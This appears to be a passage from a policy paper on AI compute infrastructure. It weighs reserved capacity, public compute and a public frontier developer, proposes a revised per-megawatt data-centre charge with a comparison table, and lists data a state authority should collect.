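A government can reserve capacity for newcomers, as Executive Order 14141 would have done for a consortium. The main objection is that the capacity may stand idle if the newcomers can't raise enough money. At New Carlisle's cost per megawatt, even a 100 MW site full of chips would cost about $3.8 billion. Reserving part of an existing data centre is cheaper for tenants, but under the order's term on spare compute, an owner that needed all its chips for frontier training would have had nothing to share.

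Public compute avoids dependence on a competitor. A government buys or rents chips and lets universities and small firms use them. New York does this with Empire AI, which is exempt from the state's pause. Outside researchers could use the chips to test models without asking a developer for computing time. The main objection is the continuing cost, since the Carnegie model assumes that owners replace their chips every four years, and a programme that stops buying new chips is soon of little use for frontier work.

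The most ambitious remedy is a publicly run developer that trains frontier models cautiously. It might set an example, share its safety research and give the government its own experts. Jensen and colleagues' results on subsidies support the idea only if the government funds the developer generously. The main objection is that a public developer would add another competitor to the race unless it replaced an existing one or was far ahead.

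A public developer might not stay cautious either. Executive Order 14141 required companies on federal sites to offer the government their models for national security uses, which suggests a government may also have reasons to hurry. Public compute for testing seems a safer first step, since it can help outside researchers without creating another frontier developer.

### The example rule rewritten

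| Part of the rule | Original term | New term | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | $20 million per site and $1 million per MW, from 50 MW | $1.1 million for each MW above a company's first 50 MW in the state | Small projects no longer pay more per megawatt, and stopping at 49 MW saves almost nothing. |
| Counting | Each site separately | All sites that the same company controls or rents, including existing ones | A large company can't avoid the charge by splitting its project. |
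| Wait | One year | A decision as soon as the review is complete, and within a year at most | For a company that owns its chips, delay costs more than the charges. |
| Earlier applicants | Exempt from all terms | The same terms, with credit for spending they can't recover | They keep the value of what they spent without gaining a large lead. |
| Safety and security | None | The owner meets a security standard, and frontier developers at the site have a testing agreement with a specialist regulator | Each company has duties it can carry out, and planners don't have to judge AI models. |

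A newcomer with a 100 MW site now pays $55 million instead of $120 million, and one with a 1,000 MW site pays $1.045 billion instead of $1.02 billion. Towns lose some money as a result, and a town that hosts a newcomer's 50 MW site receives nothing.

The new rule has no cap or reserved capacity, because a cap in a single state would mostly send projects elsewhere and newcomers might leave reserved capacity idle. Developers could also train in another state to avoid the safety term, so the term would work better if many states adopted it. If there is no specialist regulator, the state should leave out the testing agreement but keep the security standard for the building.

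### What the authority should record

The authority should start collecting data before it announces the rule, so that it can compare the results with what happened earlier. It needs:

- **Applications:** the date, size, owner, intended tenant and result of each, with the reason for any withdrawal. Many projects just below 50 MW would suggest that companies are still avoiding the charge.
- **Ownership and use:** who owns and who rents the capacity at every site each year, since either group can become more concentrated without the other.
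- **Delays:** how long each project waits for permits, grid connection and equipment, recorded separately.
- **Construction:** the capacity on which work starts each quarter, in the state and in similar states without the rule.
- **Safety:** each frontier developer's compute for safety research, time spent testing before release, and serious incidents. The specialist regulator should collect these figures and keep commercially sensitive details from landlords and rivals.
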